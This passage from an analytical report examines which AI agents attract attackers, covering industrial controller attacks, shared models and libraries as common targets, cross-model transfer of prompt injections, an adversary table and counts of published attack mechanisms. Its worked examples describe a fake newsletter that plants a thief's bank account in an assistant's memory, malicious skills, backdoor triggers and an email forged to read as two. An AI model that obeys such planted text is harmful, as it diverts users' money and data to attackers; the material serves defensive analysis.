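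When an agent can approve payments, the amount a thief can steal through it rises almost in step with its approval limit, so an agent that can approve $100,000 is a more attractive target than one that can approve $100. But the thief also has to keep the money. Stolen bank credentials reportedly sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account, which Herley attributes to the difficulty of cashing them in. Money from a false supplier payment may be easier to keep than money stolen from a personal account, because the payment looks like ordinary business and the company may not question it until the money has gone.

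The thief also has to find such an agent, which is hard while they are rare. Suppose one company in 10,000 has a suitable agent and one attempt in 20 must succeed for him to make a profit. By Herley's reckoning, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among companies with a suitable agent as among the rest (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). A stranger usually can't look up whether a company's agent makes payments, or how large those payments can be. This difficulty may protect a powerful payment agent for a while, unless the thief can use a scalable attack that reveals which companies have one.

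### Open machines that criminals ignored

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small computers that open valves, run pumps and operate factory equipment. Many use protocols that were designed for private cables and have no passwords or encryption, so anyone who can reach one of these PLCs over the internet can send it commands. For nearly a decade, researchers warned that attackers would do so. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (2020), Dodson, Beresford and Thomas tried to explain why hardly anyone had. The title refers to Mirai, malicious software that took over as many as 600,000 webcams, routers and similar devices after it appeared in 2016.

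Earlier surveys had found about 8,000 industrial devices open to the internet in 2011 and 60,000 in 2016, and by 2020 there were nearly 100,000. In a study led from the University of Cambridge, Dodson and colleagues first tracked more than 10,000 of these devices over four years, using records from Shodan and Censys, two search engines that scan the internet and publish details of the devices that respond. They identified individual devices by their serial numbers or by names the owners had chosen.

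More than 60 per cent of the devices stayed online at the same address for years. Fewer than a quarter ever received a software update, and among the Siemens controllers only 0.5 per cent did. Owners were connecting the newest models as well as old ones. Attackers could therefore find targets easily and take their time attacking them. For some types of device, a single search gave the address, manufacturer, model and software version.

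The researchers then looked for attackers in three places. SecuriOT, a security company, gave them a year of records from 120 honeypots that imitated controllers and other industrial equipment in 22 countries. About 1,000 of some 80,000 interactions were attempts to change how the equipment behaved. All but nine of these came from versions of the Mirai malware trying to log in to an imitation router. The other nine used industrial protocols to disable the device or replay commands to it.

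The second source was more than 70 million posts from criminal forums, covering over ten years. A search for industrial terms produced more than 13,000 posts, but fewer than 30 relevant threads remained after the researchers discarded news stories, wild claims and unrelated uses of the same words. Some contained lists of exposed devices or videos of people changing thermostats through a web page. One user, who said he worked for a power company, offered physical access to smart meters, but the researchers found no sign that anyone had offered to pay him. Forum talk does seem to track crime elsewhere, since a burst of posts about the cryptocurrency Monero coincided with a rise in software that secretly mined it on other people's computers.

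For their last check, Dodson and colleagues tested whether an industrial device answered at the addresses of about 150,000 Mirai-infected machines a day. Fewer than 1 per cent of the addresses gave a valid answer. None of the infected machines was searching for industrial equipment, so the ones at those addresses were probably routers that shared an address with a controller.

These results are strong evidence that criminals weren't attacking controllers on a large scale. They are much weaker evidence about targeted attacks, because someone who has already chosen a power station has no reason to touch a honeypot. Dodson and colleagues also left out Russian-language posts and well-known state operations such as Stuxnet, which reached industrial equipment through Windows computers inside the plant.

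### Why exposure was not enough

To explain the missing attacks, the researchers compared seven large criminal or destructive campaigns, including Mirai and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. From these they built a checklist with three parts, all of which they argue must be present in high measure before attackers exploit a population of devices on a large scale:

- **A vulnerable population.** The devices are online, numerous, alike and slow to receive updates. They have computing power to spare and react predictably to an attack.
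- **An incentive.** The attacker can gain money or advance a cause, at low cost and with little risk of punishment.
- **Tools.** The attacker can write an exploit, adapt an existing one or buy access from someone else.

When many systems are vulnerable, people have a reason to build tools to attack them, and once somebody shares a tool, less skilled attackers can use it too. The Mirai malware, for example, spread much more widely after its author published the code.

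Exposed controllers did not meet several of these conditions. They came from dozens of manufacturers, none of which had made as many as 10,000 of them, while people's homes contained about 1.2 billion smart devices. An exploit for one family of controllers might reach only a few thousand machines. Each controller also belonged to a different physical system, so an attacker couldn't predict the effects of interfering with it. A criminal who wanted to use a machine unnoticed for years would want to avoid stopping a pump by accident.

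Industrial controllers were also hard to make money from. Most were too weak to mine cryptocurrency and held no customer records or other files worth a ransom. If a criminal encrypted one, the plant could treat it as a broken part and replace it. Developing the attack could take months of specialist work and thousands of dollars' worth of test equipment. Courts had also punished people who attacked industrial systems, while Mirai's creators avoided jail even after they were convicted. Criminals who wanted to extort an industrial company could often stop production with ordinary ransomware on its Windows computers.

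The checklist is a sensible explanation, but the study can't show which missing condition mattered most, because all seven comparison cases were attacks that happened and controllers lacked several conditions at once. The researchers also judged themselves whether each condition was met. Still, there were no buyers on the forums, which fits the idea that access to a controller was worth little to criminals.

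Control over infrastructure that is worthless to a thief could be valuable to a hostile government. As an invented example, suppose an attack on a town's pumping station costs $10,000 to prepare and works half the time. A thief demands $50,000 to give back control, but towns can run the pumps by hand, so only one in twenty pays. He collects $1,250 per attack on average, so he loses $8,750, before counting the risk of prison. Now suppose a hostile government would be willing to spend $1 million to cause the same disruption some other way. The attack is worth an expected $500,000 to that government, and its officers are unlikely to stand trial abroad.

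Control over machinery becomes worth money to a thief when the owner can't manage without the machine. If the town couldn't run the pumps by hand and always paid, the thief's expected takings would be $25,000 and the attack would make a profit.

Governments may also value access that they don't use. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter by Hammer that draws on official documents, recounts a February 2024 US warning that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. A thief, by contrast, earns nothing while waiting and may lose access.

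Owners had little reason to protect their controllers while criminals stayed away. A basic security device could cost as much as the controller, and protecting a connection generally took two. Dodson and colleagues thought many owners may have been making a rational choice. But that choice left the controllers open to attackers whose motives differed from those of criminals.

### The attackers who came later

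Dodson and colleagues expected criminal interest to grow as industrial devices became more alike and more powerful. They pointed to shared software such as CODESYS, which already ran on at least 360 types of device. Attacks did increase, but the best-documented ones came from political groups, and they targeted ordinary controllers with weak passwords or none.

In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, began attacking controllers made by Unitronics. It compromised at least 75 of them. According to Hammer, at least 34 were at water and wastewater systems. One controller, at a station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, still had its factory password. Its screen displayed the message "You have been hacked", and the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand.

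Pro-Russian activists soon did something similar. The FBI's *Pro-Russia hacktivists conduct opportunistic attacks against US and global critical infrastructure*, a joint advisory from December 2025, describes a low-effort routine in which the activists scan the internet for control screens that allow remote access, guess the password, change some settings and record the result. They often look up the company only after breaking in, and frequently misidentify it. Herley's problem of finding suitable victims hardly applies to them, because almost any exposed plant will do.

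The FBI and its partners judge that these groups mainly want notoriety. They exaggerate their successes and often misunderstand the equipment. Usually, operators temporarily can't see or control a process from their screens and have to manage it by hand. Some attacks have caused physical damage, but none had caused injuries by the time of the advisory. Hammer reports that attackers from the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn caused a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, to overflow for 30 to 45 minutes in January 2024.

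These groups' history is some of the best evidence that authority itself attracts attackers. The Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which Russian military intelligence probably helped create, started in 2022 by flooding websites with traffic and moved on to industrial systems in late 2023. Some of its administrators, unhappy with the support they got from the military, later helped found Z-Pentest, which largely avoids attacks on websites. The FBI says Z-Pentest claims industrial break-ins to get more media attention. An attacker who wants publicity gains more from controlling a pump than from taking down a website for an hour, even if neither makes any money.

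In 2026 the attacks became more skilful. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued in April and updated in July, describes a campaign against water, energy and local government. The attackers rented servers, installed the manufacturers' programming software and used it to connect to badly configured controllers. They copied the files containing each controller's instructions, altered or deleted some of the instructions, and falsified the readings on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so equipment could become unsafe without warning.

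The agencies believe the attackers aimed to cause disruption, and that the campaign escalated because of Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. A few victims lost money, but the advisory describes no attempt by the attackers to profit.

A wave of attacks on water systems followed. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that CISA had counted more than 100 targeted systems in July and that some of the attacks had disrupted operations. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (Jones, 2026) said Iran-linked groups were suspected. *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*, a Vietnamese news report in Báo Mới on an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said the campaign had reached at least 12 states. The attackers changed addresses and passwords to lock out the engineers. In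 Clayton County, Georgia, a disrupted pumping station lowered water pressure, and the authorities told residents to boil their water.

A hundred water systems in a month is still a small share of the roughly 50,000 community systems in the United States, and far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of devices that Mirai infected. The mass criminal attacks that the Cambridge researchers considered have not appeared in these accounts. But the obstacles they identified were much weaker against a patient group with political aims. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the group had spent 18 months assembling tools for equipment from several manufacturers. Each month from March to June 2026, the group added tools for another manufacturer's equipment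 or protocol to one of its servers. The variety of controllers put off criminals who wanted one attack that worked everywhere, but this group had time to assemble tools for different controllers and did not need a previously unknown software flaw.

Attacks on pump controllers increased when international conflict gave attackers with political aims a reason to act. The controllers' authority over the pumps can't explain the timing by itself, because they also had it in years with few attacks. Someone assessing an agent with similar powers has to consider who might want the physical effect, even if no thief could profit from it.

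### Where agents hold this kind of authority

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence and support "mission-critical capabilities". They give no figures, and their description fits an agent that answers a water company's email as well as one that controls its pumps. In the same guidance, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. If organisations followed this advice, few agents would have much authority over money or infrastructure.

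The guidance does show what kinds of authority worry officials. Besides the purchasing agent, it describes a customer-support agent that an attacker compromises to reach other agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, a company lets an agent install security updates on all its devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. An outsider who managed to steer an agent that administers cloud servers could have similar opportunities, since the permissions needed to maintain a system can often be used to damage it. These scenarios are invented, and they don't show how many companies have given agents such permissions.

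More detailed guidance exists for operational technology, the computers and equipment that control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published with partners in six other countries in December 2025, uses a common industry scheme that divides a plant into levels, with sensors and valves at level 0, controllers at level 1, and business computers at levels 4 and 5. AI at the lower levels is typically a narrow predictive model, such as one that detects failing machines. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data copied from the control network, and the guidance places AI agents there too.

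This suggests that most agents at utilities had little direct control over machinery when CISA and its partners wrote their guidance. The agencies recommend limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". But they expect manufacturers to sell devices with AI features for engineering and modifying control, and some existing devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection. Such devices would bring AI closer to the machinery, and an internet connection could give outsiders another way to reach the AI.

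An agent can help someone attack a plant even if it controls no machinery. Suppose the office assistant works for a water company and can search its engineering files. Its small payment limit might put off a thief, but a group planning to disrupt the water supply might want the network diagrams and safety documents, which CISA and its partners describe as highly valuable to adversaries and useful for a long time. The 2026 attackers copied controllers' project files before changing them, so they had a use for such information. Falsified readings could also mislead an AI system that analyses plant data, and the engineers who rely on its advice.

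The infrastructure attacks described above targeted controllers, operators' screens or ordinary computers, not AI agents. None is therefore a documented case of an outsider hijacking an agent that controlled physical equipment, but that danger is a reasonable inference because the machines attacked had similar authority. Such a hijacking could have happened without being recognised, because the agent would act under its own name and with its own permissions, and the plant's engineers might record the result as a malfunction.

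## Shared models and components as common targets

Counting one product's users can understate how many agents an attacker can reach, because products from different companies often depend on the same parts. The company that sells the office assistant probably rents its language model from a large provider and may use a free software library to connect the model to mailboxes. A hospital's booking agent and a bank's customer-service agent may use the same model and library. An attacker who controlled the library could then reach all three agents, even though their owners have no dealings with one another. Attackers have already exploited shared components, including LiteLLM, a library that connects software to language models, and Salesloft Drift, a chat tool for sales teams.

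*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that, if current trends continue, a few similar models will power many agents, which will share the models' security flaws. The internet already relies heavily on shared code and a few suppliers of security services, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could deepen this dependence. For example, if the same AI system writes software for many companies, their programs may become more alike even though the companies never exchange code.

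### Compromised parts and transferable attacks

An attacker can exploit what agents have in common by compromising the shared part itself, perhaps by slipping malicious code into a library update. The library's users then install the code themselves, and the attacker doesn't need to know who they are. He can also find an injection that works on one agent and try it on others, but he has to get the text in front of each agent separately, and it may fail on some of them.

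An injection that works on one agent is more likely to work on another if both run the same model, even when the agents do different jobs. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) took attacks that people had written against an email assistant and tried them unchanged on a coding agent with different instructions and tools, where they worked 37 per cent of the time. The model's provider might be able to fix such a weakness for every customer at once, but if an attack works on models from several providers, each provider has to fix its own.

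Attacks transfer between models, but unevenly. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 630 combinations of task and injection in copies of popular websites. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button or link. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that an attacker can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

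Part of this asymmetry arises because the injections succeeded at different rates, 13 per cent against GPT-5 and 43 per cent against DeepSeek-R1. Even if every injection that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1, no more than about 30 per cent of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 could have worked on GPT-5. About 27 per cent did, based on the 88.8 per cent that transferred from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1. An injection that worked on either model was roughly twice as likely as an average injection to work on the other.

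A public contest also exposed both shared and model-specific weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Some strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But the organisers also published 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen that worked on none of the closed models (those whose weights are not public). Contestants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, so the contest may overstate how easily attacks transfer.

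The software around a model also affects whether an attack works. *QueryIPI* (2025) hid an attack in a tool's description and tested it on simulated coding agents. Against the simulated version of Copilot, the attack succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the original model and almost never with a different one. The researchers attribute this to the unusual way Copilot presents its tools to the model. Across all the agents and models they tried, the attack succeeded 26 per cent of the time on average.

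The skill of writing injections may transfer between models even when a particular injection does not. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained language models to write injections, and these attackers also succeeded against models they had not been trained against. A criminal with such a tool could generate a new injection for each model, so he would not need one that worked on all of them.

### When the shared part becomes the better target

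In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) work out when an attacker should go after a shared part instead of a single peripheral target. A successful attack on the shared part harms every agent that depends on it. Nagaraj and Lee work for the Federal Reserve, but their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views. The example values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
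|---|---|---|
| *K* | Number of agents that depend on the shared part | Varies |
| *M* | Harm to each of those agents | $2,000 |
| *v* | Harm to the peripheral target | $30,000 |
| *λ* | What the attacker gains from each dollar of harm | 1 |
| *c_c* | Cost of attacking the shared part | $60,000 |
| *Π_c* | Expected cost of being identified and punished for it | $40,000 |
| *c_i* | Cost of attacking the peripheral target | $10,000 |

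Attacking the shared part is worth *λMK* − *c_c* − *Π_c* to the attacker. Attacking the peripheral target is worth *λv* − *c_i*, because Nagaraj and Lee treat the risk of punishment there as negligible. The shared part is the better choice when

*λMK* − *c_c* − *Π_c* > *λv* − *c_i*

Moving the costs to the right and dividing by *λM* gives *K* > *K\**, where

*K\** = (*λv* + *c_c* + *Π_c* − *c_i*) / (*λM*)

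With the example values, this threshold from the paper is (30,000 + 60,000 + 40,000 − 10,000)/2,000, or 60 agents. At 60 agents, attacking either the shared part or the peripheral target earns $20,000. If 100 agents depend on the shared part, attacking it earns $100,000, while attacking the peripheral target still earns $20,000.

The threshold is lower for an attacker who fears punishment less or values damage more. A government that doesn't fear punishment has a *Π_c* of zero, which lowers the threshold to 40 agents. If each dollar of damage is also worth $5 to that government, the threshold falls to 20. The threshold stays above *v*/*M* (15 agents here), where both attacks do the same harm, however much the government values damage.

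In the paper's example, a profit-seeking attacker switches to the shared component at 35.8 agents, and a disruptor switches at 4.7. Nagaraj and Lee stress that their parameters are illustrative and not calibrated to any real deployment. The example is therefore not evidence that 36 agents on one model are enough to attract criminals. Their simulation matches the formula, but this only confirms the algebra.

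Considering only two targets also leaves out the cheap, automated attacks on small products that Carlini and colleagues expect. If a criminal can attack ten peripheral targets in the time it would take to attack the shared part, he earns $200,000 from them, and the threshold rises from 60 agents to 150. Automation could also make the shared part cheaper to attack, which would lower the threshold again.

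### Does adding agents add incentive?

Nagaraj and Lee go on to claim that "adding agents adds attacker incentive". Here they let the attacker choose *p*, the probability of a successful attack on the shared part, and assume that raising it gets steadily harder. He gains *λMKp* on average and spends (*κ*/2)*p*², where *κ* sets how expensive success is. He does best with

*p* = *λMK*/*κ*, up to a maximum of 1

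Doubling the number of agents therefore makes a successful attack twice as likely. Each success also harms twice as many agents, so the expected harm quadruples. With the paper's sample values (*λM* = 1 and *κ* = 2,000), the probability of a successful attack is 1 per cent for 20 agents and 5 per cent for 100. Having more agents doesn't make an accident such as a faulty update more likely, so doubling their number would only double the expected harm.

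This result holds only if the prize rises in proportion to *K*. That is plausible for someone who wants to cause disruption, but less so for a thief, who has to turn access into money. Suppose the thief in the example has only enough money mules to cash in on 40 agents. He can then take at most $80,000, which is less than the $100,000 cost of attacking the shared part, however many agents use it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a profit-seeker's gain has a limit, but their threshold formula omits this limit.

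The result also assumes that the attacker's cost doesn't rise with *K*, but a popular component may have more money and more people protecting it. If every additional agent adds $500 to the cost of attacking the shared part, each agent adds only $1,500 to the attacker's profit, and the threshold rises from 60 agents to 80. If every agent added $2,000 or more to the cost, the shared part would never become the better target. A commercial provider can spend some of each customer's fees on security, but a library maintained by volunteers may gain thousands of users and no extra money to protect them.

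The risk of punishment may also rise with *K*. In Nagaraj and Lee's general description of attackers, the expected penalty grows faster and faster as the target becomes more important to the whole system, but in the threshold formula it is constant. If the penalty in the example were $5 times the square of the number of agents, the shared part would be the better target only when between 46 and 354 agents depended on it. Above that range, the expected penalty would be too high. This penalty curve is invented, but it shows that the incentive can fall as well as rise with the number of agents.

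Nagaraj and Lee accept the objection about cost but say their threshold already allows for it, because better protection and a greater risk of punishment both raise *K\**. They add that defenders don't know which attacker they face, and that the worst outcomes come from the attackers who care least about cost. In their example, 5 per cent of attackers are disruptors and 80 per cent of the disruptors' attacks on the shared part succeed, so catastrophes make up 4 per cent of all outcomes. These catastrophes remain the worst 4 per cent even if every thief decides the shared part is too expensive to attack.

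This is a good reason to plan for hostile governments, and the Iran-linked campaigns against water systems show that some attackers have little interest in profit. But the 80 per cent success rate is an assumption. If better protection cut it to 8 per cent, catastrophes would make up only 0.4 per cent of outcomes. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that past incidents are a poor guide to the worst cases, because most come from thieves who prefer easier targets. They may be right, but then a shortage of attacks on shared parts would hardly count against their theory.

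### Is variety a remedy?

Using several models is an obvious remedy if dependence on one creates a large target. People often support this with an analogy to farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that relying on a single algorithm can make decisions worse overall, even without a shock like crop disease and even if that algorithm is the most accurate one. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that the farming analogy proves little and that some considerations favour a single algorithm. Both papers are about decisions such as hiring, where nobody is trying to break the algorithm.

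The case for variety is clearer when there is an attacker, as the two-target example shows. Suppose 100 agents depend on one provider, well above the threshold of 60. If half of them move to another provider that is equally hard to attack, each provider has 50 agents and the peripheral target becomes more attractive than either. Splitting the agents works well if the attacker has to break into the providers' own systems, because breaking into one gives him no access to the other.

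It works less well against an injection. If an injection that beats the first group's model also works on a fraction *t* of the agents in the second group, the attacker reaches 50 × (1 + *t*) agents, which is more than 60 once *t* exceeds 20 per cent. This assumes that the second group costs nothing extra to reach. Korgul and colleagues found average transfer rates above 20 per cent for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, although their test counted clicks on a link, not complete attacks.

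Models from different companies may share weaknesses because their training data overlap and because some models learn from text that other models wrote. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents, running 23 models between them, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same way. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. These were ordinary errors, not successful attacks, but they are a reason to doubt that models from different companies have different weaknesses.

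Using a variety of models also means using some that are more vulnerable to attack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that moved half its agents from Claude to Gemini would raise the average success rate of attacks on its agents from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent. These figures are rough because contestants did not spend equal effort on every model. The company would also have to test and monitor two models.

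Whether a second model helps depends on how the company uses it. Suppose the office assistant's owner runs both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. By Korgul and colleagues' figures, 13 per cent of injections succeeded against GPT-5, about 44.5 per cent against at least one of the two models, and about 11.5 per cent against both. If either model can make a payment alone, the company is much worse off than with GPT-5 only. If both have to approve each payment, it is only slightly better off. Had the two models' failures been unrelated, only 5.6 per cent of injections would have succeeded against both. A model instructed to check payments might do better than these figures suggest, since the test didn't include checking.

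Using a variety of models can help more when agents pass attacks to one another. Nagaraj and Lee estimate how many other agents each compromised agent will compromise by multiplying the average number of connections per agent by the chance that a compromise spreads along a connection. If each agent has four connections and the chance is one in two, the result is two, and an outbreak can reach about 80 per cent of a large network. If a mixture of models cuts the chance to one in five, the result falls to 0.8 and outbreaks die out. But if an attacker then made the attack 25 per cent more likely to spread, the result would return to one, the point above which large outbreaks become possible.

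Running agents on different models does not diversify the other components they share. If all 100 agents in the example use the same library to read email, moving half of them to another model leaves the library as attractive a target as before.

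## Who attacks agents, and by what paths

The five classes of adversary in Dehghantanha's survey differ mainly in where each can put text or code. The last row of the table adds a compromised peer agent, described in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which partly covers agents that delegate work to one another.

| Adversary | Can | Cannot, with this access alone | Against the office assistant |
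|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Send prompts, files or links through any channel open to the public | Change the agent's instructions, tools or permissions | Emails the employee a link and hopes the assistant opens it |
| Malicious content provider | Write material that the agent may read later | Choose when the agent reads it | Publishes a web page with a hidden instruction |
| Supply-chain attacker | Put code or text into a component that the agent depends on | Choose which companies install it | Adds malicious code to the mailbox library |
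| Insider or developer | Change instructions, settings, secrets or stored documents | Get past limits that other people control | Plants an instruction in the assistant's setup and switches off the logs |
| Compromised service | Return false results and keep whatever the agent sends | Call the agent's other tools directly | Takes over the document search and returns a forged quote |
| Compromised peer agent | Send messages that the agent takes for a partner's | Use permissions that no agent in the chain holds | Reports a false price on behalf of a supplier |

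Attackers can combine these kinds of access. Someone who plants text on a web page may hijack one agent and then use that agent to attack its peers.

Dehghantanha counts the malicious user of a public chatbot as an external attacker, which makes sense when any stranger can start a conversation. The office assistant takes requests from only one employee, so its malicious user would be that employee or someone who had stolen her login. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents that run on shared servers, has a separate category for people who are allowed to use an agent and try to exceed their own authority through it. For example, if the assistant can search salary files that the employee can't open, she can get their contents by asking for them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) adds the case where every action is permitted and only the purpose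 is wrong. An employee about to join a competitor might ask the assistant to collect customer lists that she is entitled to read, and checking individual permissions wouldn't stop her.

A criminal who wants many victims should prefer to plant content or attack shared components. An insider may have great power over their own company's agent but none over other companies' agents, so bribing an insider makes sense only if that company is valuable enough to justify the effort.

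Researchers often leave out some adversaries to keep the problem manageable. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) considers attackers who write content and attackers who supply components, such as MCP servers (programs that offer agents tools or data through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol) and agent skills (reusable packages of instructions, sometimes with code). It assumes that users, agent vendors and model providers are honest and that the computer running the agent is secure. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* assumes that the attacker may know the agent's purpose and tools but cannot change its settings. A defence that works under these assumptions could still fail against a dishonest administrator or a hacked vendor.

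An attacker's access also doesn't determine how long an attack lasts, so *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes adversaries by their knowledge, goal and persistence as well as their position. A stranger's email may affect the assistant for a few seconds, or it may leave something behind that still affects it months later.

### From insertion to recovery

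Truong-Le and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, abbreviated here as insertion, exposure, interpretation, action, persistence and recovery. For example, suppose the vendor has given the office assistant a memory, a file of notes that it keeps and consults in later sessions. In March, a thief sends the employee a fake newsletter from her caterer, with a line asking any assistant that reads it to record a new bank account for the caterer.

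The thief completes the insertion when the newsletter reaches the inbox. Exposure happens when the employee asks for a summary of the week's mail and the software copies the newsletter into the model's context. At the interpretation stage, the model treats the line as a legitimate request and saves the account number in its memory, though it could have ignored the line as a stranger's claim. The employee gets an accurate summary and notices nothing.

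In June, she asks the assistant to pay the caterer. It looks up the note and sends the money to the thief. This is the action stage, which comes three months after the insertion, in a different session and through a different tool. Persistence began earlier, because the note had to survive until June, and it continues until someone corrects the note. Until then, every later payment to the caterer will also go to the thief.

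Recovery includes detecting the attack, containing it and repairing the damage. When the caterer complains, the company finds that the employee requested the payment and that the amount was within the limit. Nothing in June's mail looks suspicious. Even if she deleted the newsletter in March, the note remained. The company has to find the note, check what else the assistant saved in that session and try to get the money back.

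This kind of delay is common in the research literature. In 31 of the 34 attacks on memory or stored documents that Truong-Le and colleagues recorded, the planted material takes effect when the agent retrieves or recalls it. Across all attack types, 33 attacks use text in a tool's description that takes effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. By comparison, 28 attacks use outside content that takes effect as soon as the agent processes it. A tester who gave the assistant one email and checked its next action would have seen it save a note about a supplier, and might have judged it safe.

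An agent in one organisation can also act on malicious content that was inserted in another. An attacker might upload a malicious skill to a public registry, where a developer finds it and adds it to a shared project. A colleague's agent then loads the skill, even though the colleague has never visited the registry. Checking a component once may not help, because its supplier can submit a harmless version for inspection and change it after customers have installed it.

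Delay is risky for the attacker. While the thief waits, perhaps for months, the company may change caterers or the vendor may clear the assistant's memory. A spy has more reason to accept that risk. Truong-Le and colleagues identified persistent control as a goal in 15 of the 34 attacks on memory or stored documents.

### Eight mechanisms and how to read their counts

Truong-Le and colleagues searched for research papers, security advisories and incident reports published up to July 2026. They screened 186 sources, kept 98 and extracted 284 distinct attacks. They excluded hallucinations and other ordinary errors, along with attacks that only make a model write something undesirable. They assigned each attack to one of eight classes by its decisive mechanism. The examples here are simplified.

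| Mechanism | Example | Attacks | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | An email contains an order, and the agent follows it | 57 | 38 |
| Attacks on tools, MCP servers and the agent's actions | A tool's description tells the agent to send private files along with each request | 70 | 21 |
| Poisoning of memory or stored documents | A false account number stays in memory until the agent makes a payment | 34 | 21 |
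| Attacks between agents | A hijacked agent passes malicious instructions to its partners | 18 | 12 |
| Back doors | A model behaves normally until a secret phrase appears | 19 | 14 |
| Attacks on agents that operate computers or write code | An agent copies a stranger's text into a command, and the computer runs it | 24 | 10 |
| Malicious skills and other supply-chain attacks | A downloaded skill contains a script that steals passwords | 51 | 17 |
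| Manipulation of goals and plans | An attacker divides a harmful job into steps that each look harmless | 11 | 4 |

Some sources describe attacks in several classes, so the last column adds up to more than 98. The choice of class can hide similarities between attacks. The thief's newsletter reaches the assistant by email, as an ordinary injection would, but it counts as memory poisoning because the attack would fail without the memory. An agent that obeys a poisoned tool description is also following planted text, but that attack is classed under tools. Researchers therefore exploit a model's confusion between orders and information more often than the 57 attacks in the prompt injection class suggest.

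Deciding what counted as one attack was difficult. Two coders read the sources independently and recorded 280 and 251 attacks. Their lists contained 367 different attacks in total, of which only 164 appeared on both. The coders chose the same class for 79 per cent of the attacks that both had recorded and classified. In one disputed case, a hidden trigger made a model misuse a tool. One coder classed it as a tool attack and the other as a back door. It was finally classed as a back door because the trigger caused the misuse. Truong-Le and colleagues settled such disagreements by returning to the sources, but different rules for splitting and merging attacks could have produced a total well above or below 284.

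Even a perfect count of published attacks would not show how often criminals use them. A thief who sends the same malicious email to a million people adds at most one attack to the list, but a researcher who publishes ten new mechanisms can add ten. Attacks on tools outnumber prompt injections, even though more sources describe prompt injection, because the average source on tool attacks contributes 3.3 attacks, compared with 1.5 for prompt injection. The searches may also have affected the totals. Fifty of the 186 candidate sources came under a search for skills and supply chains, and only eight under a search for attacks between agents. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that their counts describe the literature and not real-world prevalence or severity.

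Researchers haven't tested all the published threats equally. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 22 that tested attacks and released code, data or other material. Most of that evidence concerned single agents and attacks through prompts, memory or tools. Attacks that unfold over long periods or across complex groups of agents received less attention. A small number of published attacks could therefore mean that a mechanism is hard to exploit or that it is expensive to study.

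### Falsifying the facts an agent trusts

An attacker can leave the user's task unchanged and falsify facts that the agent relies on to carry it out, as described in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

When the office assistant reads the employee's mail, it receives each message as a record with separate fields. The mail service supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body, so the assistant has reason to trust only the address. An ordinary program separates the fields by strict rules, but a language model has to infer from punctuation and layout where one field ends and another begins, and it can get this wrong.

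A thief can exploit such a mistake by writing one email that the model reads as two, the second apparently from the caterer. Suppose the employee has asked the assistant to pay the caterer's invoice if it matches the quote. Because the invoice is for the right amount and appears to come from the caterer, the assistant follows her instruction and pays the account listed on it, which belongs to the thief.

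Choi and colleagues express the difference from an ordinary injection in a short formula. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data and *U* the untrusted data, and let *M*(*I*, *T*, *U*) be the model's output. The attacker can add text *A* only to the untrusted data. If he gets the model to treat *A* as an instruction, then

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

In agent data injection, the model treats *A* as trusted data instead:

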